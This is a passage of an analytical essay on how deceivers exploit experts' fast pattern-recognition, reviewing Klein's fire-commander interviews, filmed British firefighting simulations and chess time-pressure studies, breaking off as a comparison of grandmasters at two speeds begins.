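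A deceiver can instead *hide the telltale cue*. An arsonist might disconnect the smoke alarm before he starts the fire. If arsonists did this in 30% of the emergencies that would have had an alarm, hearing one would still mean a 61% chance of an emergency. The bigger change would be to calls without an alarm, whose chance of being an emergency would rise from under 3% to over 9%, with no new cue to warn the dispatcher. *How to Trick Your Opponent* (Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt, 2017) makes the same distinction in sport. A volleyball player who conceals until the last moment whether she will smash or lob the ball is disguising her action, while a basketball player who looks left and passes right is giving a misleading cue.

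A deceiver can hide a cue simply by keeping the expert busy elsewhere. According to the magazine CFO, staff at the electronics retailer Crazy Eddie distracted the auditors in the 1980s with constant small talk and invitations to lunch. The founder of ZZZZ Best kept his auditors looking at its real carpet-cleaning business and away from an "insurance restoration" unit that did not exist. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) tested related tactics on auditors, including statements and minor errors meant to divert their attention.

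A deceiver who can't change the cues may be able to change the *context label*, which is what the expert believes the situation to be. If someone tells the dispatcher that a building is holding a fire drill, she will take a genuine alarm for part of the drill. The label can be true, since the building may really have held a drill that morning. Allred and colleagues call true information used to do harm "malinformation" and say researchers have studied it little. They also cite evidence that false information keeps influencing people's judgments after it has been corrected, so the dispatcher may still be slow to react when she hears that there was no drill.

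Deceivers can also *raise false alarms until people ignore the warnings*, which turns the expert's ability to learn against him. A basketball defender who falls when an attacker runs into him may win a foul, so some defenders fall on purpose. Cranford (2021) describes a study in which referees had responded to frequent faking by calling fewer fouls when defenders fell. They made fewer wrong calls but also missed more real fouls. This was a sensible response, as Cranford says. But if the dispatcher in the 30% case also learns to discount alarms, an arsonist can leave the alarm connected because the dispatcher may ignore it.

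The last method is to *manufacture urgency*. A caller who screams that the roof will fall in within a minute may be telling the truth about the fire and lying only about the time. If the dispatcher believes him, she won't stop to read the heat sensor, and in the 30% case she is back to acting on a 38% chance when the sensor would have moved it to 83% or 12%. False urgency therefore helps a deceiver most when the expert has a good check that takes time, and adds little when she would have acted on the first cue anyway.

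Deceivers can combine these methods, as a hoaxer does when he plays the recording and then shouts at the dispatcher to hurry.

### From ordinary thinking to expert vulnerability

These methods can work even on an expert who is thinking well. This is close to the central argument of Allred and colleagues, who compared research on false information with about fifty years of research on ordinary judgment. They found the same influences in both, including how much people deliberate, whether they monitor their own thinking, what they feel, and how far they trust the source. They conclude that such threats "exploit fundamental features of human cognition" and do not create anything new. Yuill, Denning and Feer (2007) had also traced people's vulnerability to deception to basic limits of the human mind in *Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception, for Use in Computer Security*.

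The argument is plausible because many of the habits that deceivers exploit are useful. For example, people give more weight to what an authority says, which is usually wise because authorities often know more. A deceiver who poses as an authority exploits this habit. Similarly, the dispatcher is right to react to alarms.

The idea that experts under time pressure are especially easy to deceive is an inference, and the review by Allred and colleagues provides no experiment that supports it. The reasoning is that these experts rely on recognition, which is an ordinary mental process, and deceivers exploit ordinary mental processes. Allred and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they point out that false information poses its greatest risks in real settings, where people may be short of time and relying on patterns. But they call the interaction between experts' strategies and false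 information "unexplored", and they ask whether expertise protects people or makes them vulnerable in new ways. "Unexplored" is a little strong, since sports scientists and accounting researchers have run relevant tests.

The inference is weakest where it relies on the word "intuitive". Kahneman and Klein distinguish intuitions that come from skill from those that come from mental shortcuts. They illustrate the second kind with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, and even at the best universities about half of the students tested gave the wrong answer. Someone who glances at a false headline and believes it is probably more like a person who answers "10 cents" than like the nurse who recognises a sick baby. Studies of headlines therefore can't show that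 the nurse's kind of intuition is easy to exploit.

In *The paradox of human expertise*, Dror (2011) argues more directly that experts are vulnerable. He says experts are fast because they attend selectively, group information into chunks, act automatically and let what they already know guide what they see. In his view, these same processes make experts less flexible, cause them to miss important information and give them tunnel vision. If so, a novice who looks at everything might notice something an expert has learned to skip. But Dror is explaining why experts make mistakes in general, and to exploit this, a deceiver would have to know what the expert skips.

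A deceiver may well be able to find out which cues an expert relies on. Experts in the same service often have similar training, so they are likely to react to a given cue in similar ways, whereas a novice's reaction is harder to predict. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, explains that predictability matters because a hacker, unlike a virus studied by an epidemiologist, can anticipate the analyst who will investigate the attack and leave evidence that points to someone else. The hacker can then exploit an analyst who settles on an explanation too early. Pareschi's remedy is to keep several explanations open until the evidence for one passes a threshold, and to set the threshold higher when more is at stake. That makes sense for an analyst who has a week, but a fire commander often faces high stakes and a short deadline together, and may have to act before any explanation has passed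 the threshold.

Experience can also teach an expert not to suspect anyone. Most of an auditor's clients are honest, so when something looks odd, he usually finds an innocent reason for it. *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* describes auditors as having a "learned tendency to overlook fraud cues" and reports that they judged fraudulent companies less accurately than honest ones unless they had been told what to listen for. The dispatcher in the 1% case has the same problem, because a habit that works for nearly every call fails on the hoaxes.

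### Why experts may be harder to fool

Expertise can also help people detect deception, because an expert who knows more about how real fires behave knows more ways in which a fake one could be wrong. Suppose a deceiver has a 90% chance of getting any one detail right, and his mistakes are independent. A novice who checks two details will accept the fake 81% of the time, while an expert who checks five will accept it 59% of the time. But an expert who has time to check only two details will do no better than the novice.

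Experts can also learn patterns of deception. In *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, experienced magicians were good at telling when a performer only pretended to move an object from one hand to the other, while inexperienced magicians and non-magicians could not tell. But when the movements were ambiguous, the experts were more likely to suspect a trick that wasn't there, and the less experienced observers were more often right. A dispatcher who becomes this suspicious will catch more hoaxes but will also delay fire engines for more genuine callers.

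Most of the evidence that expertise helps people resist deception comes from sport. Güldenpenning and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of feints and disguised moves, and in most of those that compared skilled athletes with novices, deception reduced the skilled athletes' accuracy less. But athletes face feints constantly and find out within a second or so whether they guessed right, so they meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for deceptive moves as well as honest ones. *Extending Research on Deception in Sport* notes that the frequency and order of fakes also affect how easily they work. Auditors rarely meet a fraud and may not learn that they missed one, so they have much less chance to acquire this skill. The same is probably true of fire commanders, who may have fought hundreds of fires without ever discovering that someone had staged the evidence.

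## What fire commanders report and what recordings show

The evidence that fire commanders rely on recognition comes mainly from asking them how they decided. Klein and colleagues did this in 1985, in the study that led to the recognition-primed decision model. Most of the time, the officers said they had considered only one option. This surprised the researchers, who had expected an officer short of time to narrow his choice to two options and compare those, and had thought that was a radical idea.

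### Two hours on one fire

The researchers approached ten fire departments, and seven took part. At first the researchers rode along on calls, but serious fires were too rare to justify keeping observers on standby. They relied instead on interviews of about two hours, most about a single incident that had tested the officer's command. The officer first told the story from the alarm onwards. An interviewer then went back over it with him to establish the timeline, what he could see or hear at each point, and how he had decided what to do.

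*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the *critical decision method*, the technique that grew out of these interviews. Klein and MacGregor deliberately ask about unusual incidents because an expert does routine work so automatically that he can say little about it. In a completely new situation, he is no longer an expert. His knowledge is easiest to see between these extremes, in a case that someone less experienced would probably have got wrong.

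The 26 officers described 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and one gas leak. That count is slightly high, because one enormous fire at an oil pumping station appears as three incidents, and another fire appears twice because two officers of different rank described it. The researchers divided the incidents into 156 *decision points*, moments when the officer could have done something else.

That definition was awkward because the officers often denied that they had decided anything. They said they had seen what was needed and done it. When an officer couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have done, and sometimes they suggested an alternative themselves. Many of the 156 decisions therefore did not feel like decisions to the officers who made them. It was reasonable to count these, but including them lowered the share of decisions that involved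 a comparison.

### What the officers said they did

The researchers sorted the decisions by how the officer had reached them. The pumping station fire was so different from the rest that they reported it separately.

| How the officer decided | Other incidents | Of these, within a minute | Pumping station | Of these, within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the scene to something familiar | 117 | 108 | 10 | 6 |
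| Compared options | 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Devised a new option | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All decisions | 134 | 116 | 22 | 6 |

The officers made 127 of the 156 decisions (81%) by matching and 18 (about 12%) by comparing options. Officers matched the scene to a specific past event in only three cases. For instance, one commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof during a fire, and had the crowd moved back.

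The comparisons were simple. One chief had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and he chose a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another officer was checking houses near a gas leak and found one empty. He considered breaking in but looked for the owners or a key instead, because he didn't want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons". Each officer weighed options he already had and decided based on one consideration.

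These cases weaken one of the three reasons Klein gives, in his chapter of *Decision Making in Action*, for believing the officers when they said they had not compared options. The officers insisted on it, the other way of deciding that they described made more sense, and people are unlikely to be able to use analytical methods in less than a minute. The third reason holds for formal analysis, in which someone scores every option on every point. But outside the pumping station, officers made half of their ten comparisons in less than a minute, so an officer could have compared two options in a few seconds and forgotten it by the time of the interview.

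Klein and colleagues admit that they estimated only how long the officer took to choose an action, not how long he spent working out what was going on, which in many cases was the more important part. A commander who studies a building for three minutes and then immediately orders an evacuation therefore counts as having decided in under a minute.

One rescue shows the officers' usual method and why the figures don't measure how well it worked. A woman had fallen from an overpass and was lying semi-conscious across the metal supports of a motorway sign. Two of the lieutenant's men climbed out and held on to her while he decided how to secure her. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and decided it was too dangerous. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, tried to think of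 another way to use it, and then remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He took less than a minute and never compared two options side by side.

The belt was made to go over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender. She slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder that the lieutenant had ordered raised below her. Afterwards the lieutenant realised that he could have tied a rope around her wrists. He had stopped at the first option that passed his mental simulation, which had left out the size of the belt. The woman survived, so the decision looks like a success, but the researchers classified only how he made it.

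### The hot, quiet house

In three of the 127 matches, the officer acted because the scene did *not* match what he knew. One was the house fire in which an officer ordered his crew out shortly before the floor collapsed. Klein and colleagues describe it briefly in the body of their report and more fully in an appendix.

In the longer version, the officer was a captain whom the overall commander had sent to cover the ground floor of a house. There was smoke but no visible fire. He and his men broke down the front door, and within three minutes they had reached a living room and gone through an archway. In the room beyond, flames shot up now and then, and kept coming back when the men put water on them. The captain sent the man holding the hose outside to rest and took the hose himself.

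The captain usually left the ear flaps of his mask open, so he could feel how hot the room was and hear how quiet it was. The water was making no difference to the heat. "If you cool something down, it becomes cool and this didn't," he told the interviewers, adding that the quiet was what got to him. He ordered everyone out. As the men left, they asked where their colleague was. The captain had sent the man out himself, but he now thought he was missing and stayed behind. He was at the window, asking about the man and calling for another hose, when the floor fell in in the next room, which his men had just passed through. He jumped out of the window and only then learned that the fire had been in the basement.

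The captain left because the fire wasn't behaving as it should, though he could not explain why. He had never suspected a basement fire. If a deceiver had arranged the scene, the captain could have escaped the same way, without working out who had deceived him or how. But he might have missed the anomaly if his ear flaps had been closed.

The story is weaker evidence of what the captain was thinking than it seems. He told it ten years later, having known all that time that the fire was underneath him, which explains both the heat and the quiet. People tend to remember best the details that turned out to matter. In the shorter version, he calls his decision a "sixth sense", and the researchers infer that he noticed a mismatch. That version also leaves out the missing man and has the crew safely outside before the floor collapses. The inference is still a good one, since the captain did name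 the cues, but nobody can check whether he noticed them in that order or whether they were all he noticed.

In another fire from the same interviews, the anomaly came much later. The fire, probably arson, had started in the old servants' quarters behind a mansion converted into apartments. The battalion chief tried to hold it at the back of the building. When his crews met too much heat in the front, he realised the fire was getting in there too, so he had the roof and windows opened and sent men up to the second floor. They pulled down a ceiling to look into the attic and found nothing. The chief and his superior went up to supervise, 95% sure the fire was out. Then they saw it coming up the only staircase. It had travelled down to the floor below through a space inside a wall. Everyone got out through the windows, but the building could not be saved.

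The chief did check, but he looked in the attic because of how he pictured the fire. The researchers found no sign that he had compared different pictures of the fire at any stage, and they say he changed his mind only when important information arrived, which was too late. They say the arsonist may have set a second fire that failed to light at first. Even if he did, nothing suggests that he meant to mislead the firefighters, so this is a case of recognition failing without deliberate deception.

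### A fire outside everyone's experience

The pumping station fire began on Christmas Eve, with a wind chill of 40 degrees below zero. A huge oil tank had ruptured and the oil had caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Other tanks stood nearby, and pipes ran from the site underneath the whole town. The site had no water supply and very little foam. Fire companies came from six small towns, and because the men wore ski masks against the cold, it was hard to tell who was in charge.

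One of the chiefs said "our heads were like stone". On the first night they held one conference after another about how to divide the fire into parts they could handle. They decided to spray foam at a burning tank from a truck on the road, because they might have lost a $400,000 vehicle by driving closer and they refused to send men up the side of the tank. The wind blew the foam away. They met several times the next day, with about 50 people drifting in and out. Specialists from an oil company then arrived, boasted about their courage and climbed the tank, but their truck ran short of fuel and they couldn't pump enough foam up to the rim. Finally, two men from another firm came at four in the morning, and the chiefs saw at once that they knew what to do and where to get the equipment. It still took a week in all to bring the fire under control.

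Nine of the 22 decisions at the pumping station took more than five minutes, while none of the 134 decisions at the other incidents did. Officers compared options in eight of the 22, against ten of the other 134. The recognition-primed decision model predicts both differences when experts have no pattern to match.

But besides facing an unfamiliar fire, the chiefs were deciding as a group, so they had to put their options into words to agree on a plan. They also usually had more time than at the other fires. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberation may have had more to do with the group than with any individual's thinking. We can't tell from one fire which of these differences slowed the chiefs down. And although they didn't know how to put out the burning tank, they did know how to protect a building or lay a hose, and the researchers coded ten of the 22 decisions as matches,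 six of them made within a minute.

Experts are hard to identify. Both teams of specialists had the right title, and the chiefs could tell them apart only by watching them work.

### What can go wrong in an interview

Some of the weaknesses of the 1985 study come from its reliance on memory. Eleven of the 32 incidents were less than three months old, but 13 were more than a year old and four were more than five. The researchers argue that people remember unusual events at work better than routine ones. That is probably true of the main events, but it is less clear that people remember alternatives they thought of for only a second or two.

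The study gives two accounts of some events. In one account of the plastics factory fire, the commander went up to the spongy roof himself because he knew that an inexperienced crew could be wrong about it. Elsewhere, Klein and colleagues describe the same fire from the point of view of a captain on the roof. He had not worked with this commander before and felt that the commander was not taking his warning seriously, so he climbed down to repeat it in person. Both accounts may be true, but the first shows the commander checking a warning that, in the captain's account, he nearly ignored.

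The fire in the laundry chute, which Klein uses to illustrate his model, also looks different in the original notes. In the appendix to the 1985 study, the researchers say that the commander's first assessment was wrong because it was incomplete, and that his later attempts to catch up were "too little, too late". He also hadn't told his lieutenant which floor to go to. None of this contradicts the model, which describes how people decide, whether or not they decide well. But someone who read only Klein's chapter could easily take the case as a demonstration of skill.

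The coding has problems of its own. The researchers say that their analysis of the decision points was largely inferential. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, so they read and criticised each other's work instead of formally testing whether two people would code an incident the same way. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein cites a later test in which coders using his group's methods agreed 87% to 94% of the time. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show that the accounts they coded were accurate.

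The percentages also can't describe firefighting in general. The officers and interviewers picked incidents that were recent, dangerous or unusual, and a disappointing outcome was among the reasons for picking only five of the 32. Klein and MacGregor warn that vivid events come to mind most easily, which affects which events an expert chooses to describe. Klein and colleagues reply that choosing hard cases should have produced more deliberation, so recognition must be at least as common in ordinary work. This is a fair point about how often officers use recognition, but it doesn't show how often recognition misleads them. An officer can only describe mistakes he knows about. If someone fooled him completely, he will remember that fire as a routine success and have no reason to bring it up.

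The researchers looked first for deliberation, with questions designed to bring out rules, calculations and rejected options. They asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none of these. They avoided asking officers why they had done something, because people asked this tend to make up plausible reasons. The officers also did not change their accounts when the interviewers pressed them about alternatives. All this makes it unlikely that they were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The researchers also wrote that they did not present their data "as firm evidence supporting our model", and described them as a source of hypotheses.

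Researchers can avoid relying on memory by having people talk while they decide. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes asked professional city firefighters to act as commander in simulated fires and recorded what they said as the incidents unfolded. Simulation also lets researchers give an expert and a novice exactly the same fire, which is impossible in interviews about real incidents. But Klein and MacGregor point out that people solve familiar problems so quickly and automatically that they may be unable to describe how, whereas an unfamiliar problem produces a rich commentary. An expert who recognises a fire may therefore say very little while a novice who works it out step by step says a lot, so thinking aloud can make them seem to differ more than they do.

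### Experts and novices

The 1985 study included no novices, so it could not show that recognition was related to experience. In 1987, Calderwood, Crandall and Klein interviewed 12 expert and 12 novice fire commanders, covering 104 decision points in total. Recognition accounted for 58% of the experts' decisions and 46% of the novices', based on 81 of those decision points.

*Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) summarises the other results. The novices deliberated more about which option to choose. When the commanders in the study deliberated, they most often considered the nature of the situation. Less than 12.5% of the decisions involved weighing options against each other at the same time.

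Both groups reported using recognition for around half of their decisions, and commanders in this study seldom compared options side by side. The groups differed in how often they deliberated about options, but the gap in their use of recognition is small enough to be chance. Calderwood, Crandall and Klein concluded that recognition is a salient characteristic of the expert. It is safer to say that experts may use it somewhat more. They plausibly also have better patterns to recognise, but these percentages don't show that, because the interviews did not establish whose decisions were better.

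The figures are also hard to reconcile. If recognition accounted for only about half of the decisions, the rest involved something else. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein says his group counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even if he abandoned the comparison or made it for only a small part of the incident. The 12.5% is presumably based on a stricter definition or a different set of decisions. Either way, the claim that experts rarely compare options is true only if brief or abandoned comparisons don't count.

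Klein's chapter gives another reason to be careful with the 80% figure from 1985. He says it covers every decision in the incidents, including trivial ones, whereas the comparison with novices covers only the more difficult command decisions, on which the experts' figure was 58%. The 1985 report, however, describes its decisions as non-trivial.

In the same chapter, Klein reports that his group coded 42% of decisions by tank platoon leaders as recognition, nearly as high as the figure for novice fire commanders. The platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training. With so little training, they had little chance to learn any patterns, so the result is more awkward for the theory than Klein allows. He points out that the figure is below 50%, in line with his claim that less experienced people rely more on analysis. The figure is probably this high because the coding can't distinguish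 an expert who recognises the right action from a beginner who has only one idea, since neither compares options and both may act at once.

### Commanding a fire from a distance

Taynor and colleagues studied how commanders decide when they can't feel the heat or watch the smoke, as they could at a house fire. The 17 commanders were highly experienced members of two national teams managing a large forest fire, with thousands of firefighters under them. Two observers worked at the command posts and interviewed the commanders about 110 decisions while the fire was still burning, so their memories were fresh.

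The researchers expected these commanders to use recognition less than those in the city, because they had more time and had to agree with more people. They did, and Klein gives the figure as 51% of decisions. The share was 56% for decisions about fighting the fire and 39% for decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command. There were only about 30 organisational decisions, so this gap could be chance. If it is real, the same group of people relied on recognition more when fighting the fire than when managing the organisation. Someone with 24 years of experience may recognise what a fire needs and still have to think hard about what to do with a colleague. But the gap could also arise because disputes about people are less urgent than fires, and because a commander may have to justify his decision to others, which Klein says encourages analysis.

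Taynor and colleagues found that these commanders depended heavily on other people, inside and outside their organisation, for critical information, and could seldom rely on what they saw for themselves. This finding is more important for the question of deception, because someone who wanted to mislead the commanders might be able to do it with a false radio report instead of faking smoke.

By contrast, one of the chiefs from 1985 was responding to a call about a tractor-trailer accident when he saw a huge column of black smoke that was not where the dispatcher had said. He drove towards it and found a tanker on fire, and one of the first things he did was radio in the correct address. He corrected an honest mistake about the location within minutes because he could see the smoke himself and it was hard to misread. A commander in a tent miles from the fire would have had to send someone to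 look, or wait for a second report that disagreed with the first.

Taynor and colleagues observed that the teams talked openly about differences in how they saw the situation. They did not test how the commanders handled false reports, but talking this way might help a team catch one if the people who disagree have separate sources. If everyone is relying on the same radio message, they may all agree on the same mistake.

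### Cameras at real fires

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) filmed UK Fire and Rescue Service incidents from the commander's point of view. They had the footage coded independently and used it to help the commanders recall what they had been thinking. The commanders' decision making differed markedly from the models on which the official guidance was based. *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue*, by Cohen-Hatton and Honey, summarises the usual sequence as gathering information and then acting, often without an explicit plan in between.

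This supports what the officers said in the 1985 interviews, that they took in the scene and then knew what to do, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory for the order of events. If they had been making and comparing plans and later forgot doing so, we would expect a camera to catch more of it, at least when they talked to their crews.

When a commander gives an order without announcing a plan, a recording can't show whether he recognised the situation, planned silently, followed a rule he learned in training, or was just in a hurry. Asking him about the footage afterwards helps to narrow this down, and watching it should improve his memory of what he could see and when. But he may also infer his reasons from the footage instead of remembering them. If he sees himself look at a window and then call for a ladder, he may conclude that he recognised something at the window, just as anyone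 else watching would.

### A sinkhole and a burning flat

Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, gave commanders a situation where the usual response was not good enough. British firefighters have a standard procedure for most incidents, but national guidance lets commanders use "operational discretion" to depart from it in certain conditions, for example to save a life or stop an incident from getting worse.

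The researchers recruited 43 commanders from 15 fire services, who averaged 23 years' service and 16 years in command roles. Each commander dealt with two simulated incidents on the same day, with the order reversed for about half of them. The scenes appeared on a large screen, and actors played police officers, paramedics and relatives. The commander wore a chest camera, and other cameras filmed the room.

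In the first incident, five young children had fallen into a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The standard procedure was to wait for a specialist rope team. Using discretion could mean sending a firefighter down straight away on equipment that could lower him but not raise him, or sending a crew down two long ladders tied together. In the second incident, a flat in a high-rise block was on fire, with little danger to life or property. The standard procedure was to set up two floors below and send in two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and one to protect the first crew's way out. Using discretion meant sending in only one crew, and nothing about the incident justified it.

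Commanders should therefore have departed from procedure at the sinkhole and kept to it at the flat. Only five of the 43 did both, and 18 did the opposite. Another 15 kept to procedure both times, and the remaining five departed from it both times. In all, ten commanders used discretion at the sinkhole, where the guidance allowed it, and 23 used it at the flat, where it didn't. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

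Butler and colleagues suggest that stress was responsible. Laboratory studies have found that people under acute stress fall back on rules and habits, but the guidance calls for flexible thinking in the most stressful situations. To measure stress, the researchers took a drop of blood before and after each incident and tested how strongly the white blood cells responded to a chemical. The response was weaker after the sinkhole but not after the flat. The commanders' own stress ratings rose in both incidents and differed clearly between them at only one of four checks, when they averaged 5.3 out of 10 at the sinkhole and 4.8 at the flat.

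The explanation is possible, but the study doesn't establish it. There was only one incident of each kind, and the two differed in many ways besides stress. A commander who has dealt with dozens of flat fires may feel confident enough to depart from procedure, whereas few commanders can have rescued children from a sinkhole. The researchers also don't report whether the commanders most stressed at the sinkhole were the ones who kept to procedure, which would be a more direct test.

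The 33 commanders who waited for the rope team also may not all have made a mistake, since the guidance permits discretion in such a case. A commander might have thought carefully about putting a firefighter into a hole with no way to pull him out, and decided against it. Butler and colleagues treat the use of procedure as rule-following and the use of discretion as deliberation, but the video shows only which action the commander took. The departures from procedure at the flat are especially hard to see as deliberation, because sending one crew straight in could well have been the first thing that came to mind.

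Rank made little difference to how well commanders chose. Among the 11 more senior commanders, one used discretion only at the sinkhole and four used it only at the flat. Among the other 32, four used it only at the sinkhole and 14 only at the flat. Four of the senior commanders used discretion in both incidents, compared with one of the others, so seniority may make people readier to depart from procedure in general. These numbers are very small, and the study can't show how novices would have done because it included none.

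### Rules, patterns and false cues

Much of the apparent contradiction between the British results and the earlier American ones is probably a difference in labelling. Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions that followed a simple rule and found none that fit, while many of the commanders at the sinkhole seem to have done little except follow rules. But the American researchers were looking for rules that a complete novice could safely apply. A commander has to recognise what kind of incident he is facing before he can apply the right procedure. Klein's group would count that as a match, while Butler's would count it as following the rules.

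On this reading, both the interviews and the recordings show that experienced commanders often go from taking in a scene to acting on it without visibly comparing plans. The filmed simulations also show that their response can be wrong by their own service's standards, which was not scored in the 1985 interviews. Neither method can rule out a quick comparison that leaves no trace in the commander's behaviour or memory.

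None of these researchers tried to deceive a commander either. The closest they come is a hypothetical case in Klein and MacGregor's description of their method, in which an enemy shows a battle commander a few of the activities that preceded a past attack. The commander sees the resemblance, ignores the other things those activities could mean, and reacts wrongly. Klein and MacGregor offer this as an example of a general bias in judgment and give no evidence that it has happened.

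A simulator like the one Butler and colleagues used would be a good place to test whether commanders check what they are told. The researchers controlled everything the commander could see and hear, including the pictures on the screen and the radio messages, but they wrote the incidents so that the information was true. They could as easily have had an actor tell the commander that the flat was empty when it wasn't, and filmed whether he sent anyone to check.

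## What happens to experts' accuracy when time is cut

Researchers can study how much experts deliberate by cutting the time available and measuring how much worse their decisions become. An interview or a film of a fire can't show how much silent thinking went into an order. If experts rely mostly on recognition, they should lose little accuracy under time pressure, and novices should lose more.

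Chess suits this test. Elo ratings measure players' skill, with beginners below 1000 and grandmasters typically above 2500. Clocks limit their thinking time, from about three minutes a move in a standard game to a few seconds in "blitz". Computer programs, which are far stronger than any human, can score every move in pawns, so a move scored 1.0 below the best one is about as bad as losing a pawn for nothing. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) draws on more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 professional games, whereas the 1985 interviews with fire commanders yielded 156 decisions, none of them scored.

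### The case that masters hardly need the time

In the first well-known test, Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) had three chess masters and three weaker club players play both blitz games and slower games of 40 moves in 90 minutes, and grandmasters rated the moves. The club players' moves got worse in blitz, but the masters' moves did not.

Three masters are too few to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy, and the grandmasters' ratings could easily have missed one. The ratings did not distinguish the masters from the club players even in the slow games. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, repeat an earlier critic's point that masters of that strength should have beaten those opponents almost every time.

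In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) studied a much stronger player, Garry Kasparov, who was then world champion. Kasparov had played several matches against national teams, facing four to eight strong players at once. He had little time to look ahead on any one board, yet he performed at a rating of 2646, which Gobet and Simon considered only slightly below his usual 2750.

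Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below his opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Against someone rated 2750, Kasparov at his usual strength would therefore score 50%, and at 2646 about 35%. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, doubt that Kasparov would have called this slight, since it would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. (Vidulich and Tsang give the fall as from first to about 60th, but that was van Harreveld and colleagues' figure for the rankings at the time they wrote, about a decade later.)

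Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the median rises to 2682 when four more matches are included. At that level, Kasparov would score 40% instead of 50%. But the middle half of his results spanned about 200 rating points, so the size of the drop can't be estimated very precisely. Part of it may also come from having to keep switching between boards. Playing at the level of tenth in the world is remarkable for someone with half a dozen games going at once, though it is clearly weaker than playing at the level of first.

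In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns (2004) compared many more players' results in blitz tournaments, at five minutes for the whole game, with their ratings from slower chess. The blitz results accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variation in ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz also narrowed the differences between players, but less among the stronger ones, as a theory based on recognition would predict.

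Burns's correlation shows that the best players at slow chess are mostly also the best at fast chess, but not that they play fast chess as well as slow chess. If every player made twice as many mistakes in blitz, their ranking could stay the same. Players can still think ahead in blitz. Chang and Lane (2016), whose study Vidulich and Tsang review, found that blitz players spent much of their time on a few selected moves, and that stronger players did this more.

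Van Harreveld and colleagues came to a different conclusion from the same kind of data. In both internet chess server games and world championship matches, they found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits got tighter. They infer that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. This is plausible, though the results of fast games may also be more random for reasons that have little to do with how players think, such as losing on time.

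### How big a loss counts against recognition

Researchers next disagreed about how to interpret a loss of accuracy that both sides accepted. Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games between the same top grandmasters at about three minutes a move and at less than 30 seconds a move. They counted a move as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. Blunders rose from 5.02 per 1,000 moves in the slower games to 6.85 in the faster ones. In games of 40 moves, that is an increase from about one blunder per player every five games to slightly more than one every four.

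Chabris and Hearst called the increase in blunders substantial. Gobet replied that the players made only 36.5% more blunders despite losing more than five-sixths of their thinking time. He argued that such a cut should have caused far more blunders if looking ahead were the key to their skill.

This is the best argument for recognition in the chess literature, but it assumes that a sixfold cut in searching is severe. The number of possible lines multiplies with every move a player looks ahead. If he considers three moves at each turn, searching six times as many positions gets him less than two turns deeper. Someone who thinks search matters most could therefore also expect a modest loss. Gobet himself says that without a numerical prediction, or the equivalent figures for weaker players, nobody can tell whether 36.5% is a lot.

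He also complained that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that the threshold of 1.5 pawns catches only gross mistakes, whereas top players often lose by accumulating small ones.

### First ideas and second thoughts

Moxley and colleagues (2012) instead gave players five minutes on each position, to see whether they would improve on their first idea, and asked them to think aloud. A program then scored the first move each player mentioned and the move they finally chose. The final moves were better, especially in difficult positions, for both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836).

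In easy positions, the stronger players kept their first idea more often than the weaker players did (73% of the time compared with 50%). In difficult positions they did not, keeping it 22% of the time compared with 25% for the weaker players.

Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) object in *Intuition in chess* that Moxley's study did not test intuition. Players who think aloud typically spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they propose a move, so the "first" move may already reflect a lot of thought. This is a fair objection to calling the first move intuitive, but it strengthens Moxley's main result. If some deliberation had already gone into the first move, comparing it with the final move understates how much deliberation helps.

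In a purer test, Chassy and colleagues recruited 63 players, ranging from candidate masters to eight players rated above 2700, when only 39 people in the world were. Each player saw 56 positions for five seconds each and judged who was winning, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in how far the players' judgments were from a chess program's. The better players evidently take in a great deal in five seconds. But nobody judged the positions with more time, so the experiment can't show how the time limit affected their accuracy. Judging who is winning also differs from choosing a move, which the players weren't asked to do.

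### Twenty grandmasters at two speeds

Vidulich and Tsang compared the same elite players at two speeds. In 1998 and 1999 the tournament at Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, included a blitz event alongside the main one. Twenty grandmasters, rated from 2540 to 2812, played in both events, and eight of them ranked in the world's top ten. They had about three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Vidulich and Tsang matched the games by opponent, which left 104 pairs.

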